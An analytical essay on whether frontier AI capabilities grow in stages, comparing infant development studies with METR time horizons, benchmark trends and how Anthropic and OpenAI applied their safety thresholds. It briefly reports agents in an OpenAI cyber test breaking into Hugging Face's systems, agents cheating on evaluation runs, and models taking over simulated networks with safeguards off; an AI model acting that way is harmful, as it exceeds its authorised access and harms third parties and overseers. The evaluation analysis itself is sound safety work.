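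However, Li and colleagues also found that most of the 12 abilities predicted how well a model did on 26 public benchmarks. They take this as support for the idea that simple abilities are essential to complex ones, but a general factor would produce the same correlations even if no ability depended on any other. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train a model on object permanence alone and see whether its later abilities improved, as Case and Griffin did with the number line.

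*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) goes further, attributing the fragility of AI models to a missing link between simple and complex abilities. The idea is reasonable, but the models in Li and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the agents of late 2026. Newer models may have gained some of the missing simple abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and its best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games was nearly perfect.

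However, a model that scores near 100% on two tests may not be equally good at both abilities. Flavell expected children to look most uniform at the beginning and end of learning something, and tests add to this effect because they can't measure differences above their maximum score. The unevenness shows up on tests that are still hard for models.

### One overall level or several

This favours separate levels for biology, cyberattacks and AI research, which is how the main developers already set their thresholds. Suppose an agent needs safeguards once it scores 80 in any dangerous area. An agent that scores 90 for cyberattacks and 30 for biology has the same average as one that scores 60 for both, but only the first needs safeguards against cyberattacks.

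Areas with separate levels can still be related, and the general factor is a good reason to test every area again when an agent improves sharply in one. OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity was a reason to look harder at biology and AI research, but it could not replace tests in those areas. An overall index is useful in the same way, as an easy signal of when to test.

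Measuring each area well takes many more tasks than measuring an average. The GDPx benchmark (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*) has separate sections for cybersecurity, biology and AI that improves itself. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest overall score but does badly at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 areas, or about 19 in each if they are spread evenly. With 19 pass-or-fail tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 50% will often score as low as about 39% or as high as about 61% by chance. That is a wide range for a decision about safeguards.

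An agent's abilities can also vary within a single area. An agent might be excellent at finding flaws in software but very bad at avoiding detection once it has broken in. Its average score for cyberattacks would be a poor guide to what it could do alone, since an attack may need both skills, and an even worse guide to what it could do for a criminal who already knows how to hide. A company that relies on one weak skill to keep an agent below a threshold has to find out what the agent can do when a person or better software supplies that skill.

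## Trends across successive frontier agents

A profile of an agent's strengths and weaknesses goes out of date when the developer releases its next model. Each new model is a different learner, and outsiders usually see it only through tests run around its release. Gaps between tests can make uneven progress look like a series of steps, and a study of infants measured how quickly this distortion appears.

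### Standing one day and not the next

In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues asked the parents of 11 infants to keep a daily checklist of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing. An infant counted as standing if she balanced for at least three seconds without holding on to anything. Most parents kept this up for about a year. The checklists produced 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one child.

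Only 15.7% of the records showed a single abrupt change. In the others, the skill came and went, with 3 to 72 switches per record. One infant switched 21 times between standing and not standing over several weeks.

Adolph and colleagues then deleted days from the records to see what less frequent visits would have shown. With one visit a week, 51% of the variable records seemed to contain a single step, and with one visit a month, 91% did. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) reports that testing every second day instead of every day reduced sensitivity to these changes from 100% to 57%. Gaps of more than seven days severely distorted the records, and estimates of when a skill first appeared also became less accurate.

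Some of the switching may have been chance, since an infant who can stand may not bother to on a particular day. But a researcher who visited once a month would not have known about the switching.

Long gaps between measurements have the opposite effect on continuous quantities such as children's height, where they make growth that occurs only on some days look like a smooth curve. So when tests are far apart, pass-or-fail scores tend to show steps and continuous scores tend to show smooth growth, regardless of how the change occurred between tests.

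Developers release major models weeks or months apart, so a pass-or-fail test of those models will nearly always show a step. Any intermediate stages would be in training checkpoints and unreleased models, which outsiders never test. Companies also have a reason to delay a release until the model is clearly better than the last one, and that alone would make progress look more step-like than it is.

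Adolph and Robinson warn that a six-month-old baby will not necessarily reach the abilities of today's seven-month-olds by the same path. The warning applies even more to AI, because a new model may differ from the previous one in size, training text and training method. Adolph and Robinson advise starting with widely spaced tests, then testing more often wherever performance is changing or erratic. A developer could do this with saved checkpoints, but an outside tester usually can't.

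### How METR measures a time horizon

A graded measure avoids some of these problems. The best known for agents is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays skilled people to do each task and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the agent on the same task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

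log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the time a person needs, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

Suppose an agent has α = 6 and β = 1, with t in minutes. On a 64-minute task, log₂(t) is 6, so the log-odds are 0 and the agent succeeds half the time. Its time horizon is therefore 64 minutes. It succeeds on 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks. If the next model has α = 7 and the same β, its horizon is 128 minutes.

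*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, and that agents usually finish them several times faster. The people who set the times were new to each task, as a freelancer or new employee would be, so someone who already knew the project would need less time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR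 found similar exponential trends in other areas but very different horizons, and agents did worse on messier tasks.

Long horizons are also harder to measure. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans would need for them were estimates. It also added tasks that require judgement, on which the results were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

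The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found for their own internal work, all at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference could come from converting benchmark scores into horizons, but probably not all of it.

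The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Such an error would hardly affect a chart of the trend, but it could matter a great deal to a company that sets its threshold at a particular number of hours.

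Time horizons can also exaggerate a jump. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rose as the time humans needed increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model that improved only slightly could therefore move from a horizon of 4 minutes to one of 15. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Because equal distances on METR's chart don't represent equal increases in difficulty, a sudden rise may come from the choice of tasks.

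### From mostly failed to mostly passed

Even if time horizons grow at a steady rate, leading agents can go from failing most of a fixed test to passing most of it fairly quickly. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, and the log-odds of success on any task rise by 1 with each doubling. The table shows the leading agent's success rate over time on tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Months from the start | Time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
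|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 12% |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 27% |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 14.4 | 16 hours | 73% |
| 18.0 | 32 hours | 88% |
| 21.6 | 64 hours | 95% |

A success rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, and 90% to about +2.2. Moving between them takes 4.4 doublings, or about 16 months. A company that released a model every eight months would see scores of roughly 10%, 50% and 90%. With a pass mark of 80%, it would record two failures and then a pass, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount with each release.

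The time this takes depends on both assumptions. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, the same rise would take 31 months. If the log-odds rose by 2 per doubling instead of 1, it would take 8 months.

Performance on a single task can change much faster than the average across many tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about one half therefore came mostly from averaging tasks it always completed with tasks it always failed. As models improve, tasks can switch one at a time from consistent failure to consistent success, so the average rises smoothly even though most individual tasks change abruptly. When a governance threshold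 depends on one demanding scenario, models are therefore likely to go abruptly from failing that scenario to passing it.

### Looking for a bend

Analysts can compare successive releases to examine whether the trend in capabilities changed at some point. This requires a measure that covers several years, but most benchmarks are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Analysts therefore often use composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

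In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, several kinds of steady acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. To avoid rewarding curves that merely fitted the past, Epoch AI gave each curve only the earlier data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

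On three of the four measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

This is one of the better candidates for a stage among successive models because anyone with access to the company's records could check its proposed cause, the new way of training and running models, without looking at the scores. Brainerd wanted psychologists to provide that kind of separate evidence.

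But several of the steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so a break is not needed to explain the data. Companies changed several things within a few months, including how much they used reinforcement learning and how much computing a model could use for each answer. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Recent training may have helped less on WeirdML because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models easily because they can mark answers automatically.

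Psychologists had a similar argument about vocabulary. They believed that children's word learning sped up abruptly at about 18 months, and some attributed this "vocabulary spurt" to a major change in thinking. Adolph and colleagues describe later research which found that, for most children, a steadily accelerating curve fitted better than a switch from slow to fast learning, so there was no need to explain their learning by a major change in thinking.

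A bend in a trend, like a jump, can depend on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of a scale may be a smaller improvement than a ten-point gain at the top. A company can still check whether a bend appears on several scales that work differently, as Epoch AI did.

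### Anthropic's own slope test

Developers now run tests like this themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a section on capability trajectory. It uses the company's own version of the Epoch index, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic splits the chart at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means the pace did not change.

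*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* splits the chart at Claude Opus 4.5 and reports that growth rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. The notes in *Section 2* list ratios as high as 4.28 for other splits.

Such a wide range suggests that the test is fragile. The later line may depend on very few models. If it were fitted to only two, released two months apart, 4 points of luck in the second model's score would add 24 points a year to the slope. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.

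Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 came out afterwards and scored only about 1 point above the same line. Opus 4.7 was a different, less capable model, so its lower score doesn't show a single system falling back, as it would if both scores came from one child. It did not directly affect Anthropic's slope ratio, because the calculation included only models that set a new record. This is a reasonable way to track the best available ability, but it removes the kind of reversals that Adolph and colleagues found to be common in infants.

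Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers several explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors. Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run, which brings progress forward but may be hard to repeat. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, or might have been speeding up the company's research. Todd thought chance (including catching up) and a large training run were the most plausible explanations.

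On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's index, which covers all the main companies, it was roughly on trend. Both estimates relied on Anthropic's data. Anthropic catching up with other companies would explain the difference, since the model could then be a large advance for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the field. Whether there was a break in the trend therefore depends partly on which models are included.

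### Twice as fast

By the autumn the evidence for a change of pace was stronger. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic still judged that the model's effect on the company's research was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace caused by AI.

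METR then examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It published the assessment five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

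These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. METR's doubling of the pace includes all causes. If AI is responsible for 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the doubling Anthropic had been looking for in September. METR's range is too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have only one chart to argue about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change. But he thinks the unreleased models rule that out because they kept improving at the faster rate.

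A step combined with a smaller change of pace is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted it quite well. Two of the unreleased models also seemed to be versions of models that Anthropic later released, in which case they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

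A hypothetical example shows why the two accounts are so hard to separate. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. On one account, the rate doubles to 30 points a year. On the other, the index jumps by 5 points and then rises by 24 a year. The total gains would be 7.5 and 11 points after three months, 15 and 17 after six, and 22.5 and 23 after nine. The accounts differ most just after the change, when there are usually only one or two models to test. If each score has an error of a few points, later models can hardly help distinguish the accounts.

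Either way, a change of speed is different from a new stage, because the agents could keep improving in the same respects as before, only sooner. METR's estimate also describes the pace of a whole company, which depends on its staff and computers as well as its agents. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of those two considered it the most important.

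The speed still matters for thresholds. In the earlier example, an agent needed about eight months to go from 10% to 50% on eight-hour tasks. If horizons doubled twice as fast, it would need about four months. A safety margin that allowed time for two rounds of testing would then allow time for only one.

The time-horizon trend shows less sign of a recent change than Anthropic's index does. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's previous update to its tasks, estimated that time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, or one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure in November. But METR's trend includes companies other than Anthropic, and a single line fitted over a long period could hide a recent change at one company.

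### The puzzle games since March

The scores on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions, look much more like a break in the trend. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while leading models scored below 1%. The table uses only scores from the standard harness.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% |
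| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The last figure comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rise between July and September was far larger than the rise in the four months before or the two months after.

Part of the trend's shape comes from the test. An agent has to finish one level of a game to reach the next, so a small improvement on the first level can open up several more. Progress is also hard to see when scores are near zero. Converting the scores to log-odds gives a rough check, although they are not strictly success rates. The log-odds rise from below −4.6 in March to −2.5 in July, +0.5 in September and +1.3 in November. That is at least 0.5 a month in the first period, at least 1.5 in the second, and about 0.4 in the third. On this scale, models were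 already improving quickly between March and July, but they still improved roughly three times as fast between July and September as in the periods before and after.

Sampling explains some of the remaining jump, since nobody outside OpenAI saw the models that came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and these might have scored 20% or 40%. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games after the test came out, in which case the improvement would be real but narrower than the score suggests. Even so, the agent must have changed a great deal, because Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol under the same conditions.

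A new stage would also require the high scores to come from a new way of playing. The record of each game might show this, though the scores can't. Testers could check, for example, whether GPT-6 Astra ran deliberate experiments to discover the rules while GPT-5.6 Sol mostly tried actions at random, or whether both explored the same way and Astra made fewer mistakes.

### From no runs to every run

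Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, showed an even sharper contrast. AISI measures whether agents can take over cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no route that its designers deliberately left open.

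AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what they can do, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions are a good reason not to assume that the models would do as well against a defended company, but they would explain the difference between models only if GPT-5.6 Sol had faced harder conditions.

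The scoring probably contributed more. Taking over the whole network requires a long chain of steps and is scored as all-or-nothing, so GPT-5.6 Sol's zero doesn't show how far it got. This is also only one scenario, and results on a single task can jump from failure to success while the average over many tasks rises smoothly.

However, METR's trend alone is too slow to explain the flip. Two months is little more than half a doubling, so if log-odds rise by 1 per doubling, an agent that succeeded 10% of the time would reach only about 16%. Perfect results in 11 runs don't prove that an agent always succeeds, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would get them about 9% of the time. But even a rise from 20% to 80% would require log-odds to increase by about 5 per doubling. Either this range separates agents exceptionally sharply or GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of the trend in this area,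 or both.

Results on AISI's intermediate ranges could help to show whether these models reached a new stage. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved the easier ranges and failed only on the hardest, that would suggest a single ability growing quickly past a series of fixed difficulty levels. A stage would instead make some kinds of range easy for the Astra models but not others of similar difficulty, as in Wilson's saltus model.

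The two largest jumps, on the puzzle games and on the network, both occurred between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This timing is consistent with a general stage, which would require the two abilities to rise together, but tests of released models can't show whether they did. One ability could have developed early in Astra's training and the other near the end. Someone at OpenAI would have to run both tests on saved checkpoints from that training to find out. The improvement was also uneven, since GPT-6 Astra still fell well short of a human employee on Epoch AI's research work in October.

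## What happened when developers applied their thresholds

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, while researchers can leave open whether it reached a new stage. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several such decisions since 2024, with some of the evidence behind them. If capability levels marked natural breaks, the results should have shown one when a model came close to a threshold.

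### A safety margin nobody had measured

In its first policy, Anthropic promised that its tests would warn of a dangerous ability while models still needed six times as much training to reach it. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area "were not explicitly designed to establish" this safety margin. Staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts because their methods did not let them confidently predict what a model trained at six times the scale would do.

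Suppose a model passes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the threshold is 50%. A sixfold increase in training is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success, the larger model will pass 48% of the tasks, just below the threshold, but if each adds 1, it will pass 77%. Whether a score of 20% leaves enough margin therefore depends on the rate of improvement, which Anthropic could not measure well.

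Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. That was a reasonable defence, but it made the margin depend on abilities continuing to improve smoothly. If one increase in scale could produce a jump in ability, past observations would give little warning of it. Anthropic accepted that it might later need proper numerical predictions.

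The same review disclosed that some tests had left out basic ways of improving the model's answers, such as letting it reason step by step. The models may therefore have been closer to the thresholds than they looked, though Anthropic considered a large error unlikely.

### Biology: stricter safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier model had needed. Its policy at the time required these stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the lower weapons threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model.

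Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes results from a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

| Help available | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
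| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's line for ASL-3 | About 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 fell short of the line, and every participant still made critical mistakes. Judged on this score alone, the model would have kept the weaker safeguards. But Anthropic gave the score a margin of 13 points either way, and the line falls within the resulting range of 50% to 76%. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte also questioned the model for three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many attackers.

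The gap between Sonnet 4's and Opus 4's scores is fairly wide, but it can't show that models never score in between, because it comes from only two models, a smaller and a larger one released together. Anthropic treated the two models differently, but it had set its cutoff above both scores.

The decision led Anthropic to add filters for dangerous requests and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model, so a thief would need a long time to copy it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these measures in advance, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

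According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the new filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap was not apparent from Anthropic's announcement of the commitment, but the company disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

Anthropic called the ASL-3 decision provisional and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Nine months later it still had "significant uncertainty" about the danger from Opus 4 and its successors. It had not repeated the planning trial on Opus 4.6, its best model by then, because it now saves such trials for weaker models that might need only the older safeguards. This is a sensible way to spend money, since another trial was unlikely to change how Anthropic protected its best model, but it means Anthropic may never find out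 whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example.

The problem comes from using easy tests to judge a hard task. A model that knows little biology can't give an attacker much help, so failing a quick biology test suggests that the risk is low. Once models pass these tests, Anthropic can no longer make that argument, but a pass doesn't show that the risk is high either. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test on which human experts averaged 22%, and it beat people on all four tests in another biology set. Neither result shows whether a novice using the model could do the work in a laboratory.

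The obvious next step is to test novices in a laboratory. Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one using real cells and chemicals), but that the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which acknowledges help from four Anthropic employees.

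In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, which modelled the steps of building a virus but used harmless materials. About half had only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, including the Opus 4 series, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes the trial revealed little about the effect of AI. Their estimate of the ratio between the two success rates ranged from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance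 of detecting it.

Finer scoring gave a different result, as it often does with AI agents. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers had not planned, suggested that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have given no benefit.

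AI helps novices far more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and participants in both groups of the wet-lab trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group may also have used the models badly, since 40% of them never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model identify mistakes. The trial therefore measured the participants' skill with AI as well as the models' abilities, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better.

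The trial also took so long that four new leading models came out while it was running, according to one of its senior researchers, writing for METR (2026). By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic's best model was three versions newer than Opus 4. Anthropic singled out this delay as a reason the evidence remained ambiguous.

The trial was still useful, because some people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once people had seen the trial and each other's predictions. The trial is also the closest thing to a check on the ASL-3 decision, since participants could use Opus 4 itself. It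 doesn't clearly show that the stricter safeguards were necessary, but the evidence is too weak to rule that out.

### AI research: just over the line

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

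The *Risk Report* shows why. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of AI research tasks, so those tasks could hardly have measured any greater ability. On another set it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to treat a score below 0.6, a cutoff the test's designer chose by judgement, as showing that a model was not equal to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6's score didn't show that it was equal to one, but the test could no longer rule that out.

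Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff, asking whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage vague tasks lasting a week and did not know enough about the company to set priorities.

METR (2026) reviewed the report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and thought the survey contributed little. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR also criticised the wider argument, because AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work itself.

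Given only the report's original evidence, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields. Anthropic was probably right, but it had not shown this when it made the decision.

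Anthropic had partly avoided the problem in advance. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later leading model that was clearly more capable. It said it did this "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required such a report, so Anthropic could meet one of the threshold's requirements without deciding whether a model had crossed it.

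### Changing the words

Anthropic also changed the definition of the threshold several times while its models were approaching it.

| Date | Anthropic's line for AI research | What it reported about its models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | |
| 10 February 2026 | No change | Opus 4.6 is below the entry-level line, but this is getting hard to show |
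| 24 February 2026 | Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Opus 4.6 is far from automating all of the work |
| April 2026 | A doubling of speed means AI progress, not researchers' productivity | |
| July 2026 | A doubling compared only with a world without AI does not count | In August: research is much faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| November 2026 | | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

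The February rewrite removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic had said how hard it was to apply. This made the company look further from a threshold, since a model that had been close to the old one was a long way from replacing top research teams. But Anthropic still had to argue that its models would not carry out catastrophic sabotage, which had been the main duty attached to the old threshold. That duty now applied to models that people relied on heavily and gave extensive access, and Anthropic judged that some of its models already met this second threshold.

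Anthropic said that readers had found the original wording unclear and that the April clarification did not significantly alter the policy. But the staff survey had also asked how much more productive Opus 4.6 made people. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent felt twice as productive. If the threshold had meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, the survey would have suggested that Anthropic had already reached it.

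There are good reasons to prefer the meaning Anthropic chose, especially that people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. But without Anthropic's clarification, two careful readers could have looked at the same survey and disagreed about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

By August the evidence had become harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software. The company thought AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not yet doubled its pace. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, and that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR later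 judged that the August report had understated the acceleration.

On 10 November, in an amended securities filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. As the policy allowed, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic based the crossing on a forecast rather than a test result. It doesn't seem to have used the threshold's wording to escape it, since waiting for observed results would have given it more time. But outsiders can't properly check a forecast about unreleased models, especially with most of METR's best evidence redacted.

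### Cybersecurity: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI decided much more quickly about Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model, still in development, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert opinion.

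A model can meet the Critical definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra could do either. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

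The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. Shortly before, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The two-week pause followed the break-in, so OpenAI would probably have slowed down for a while even without a threshold.

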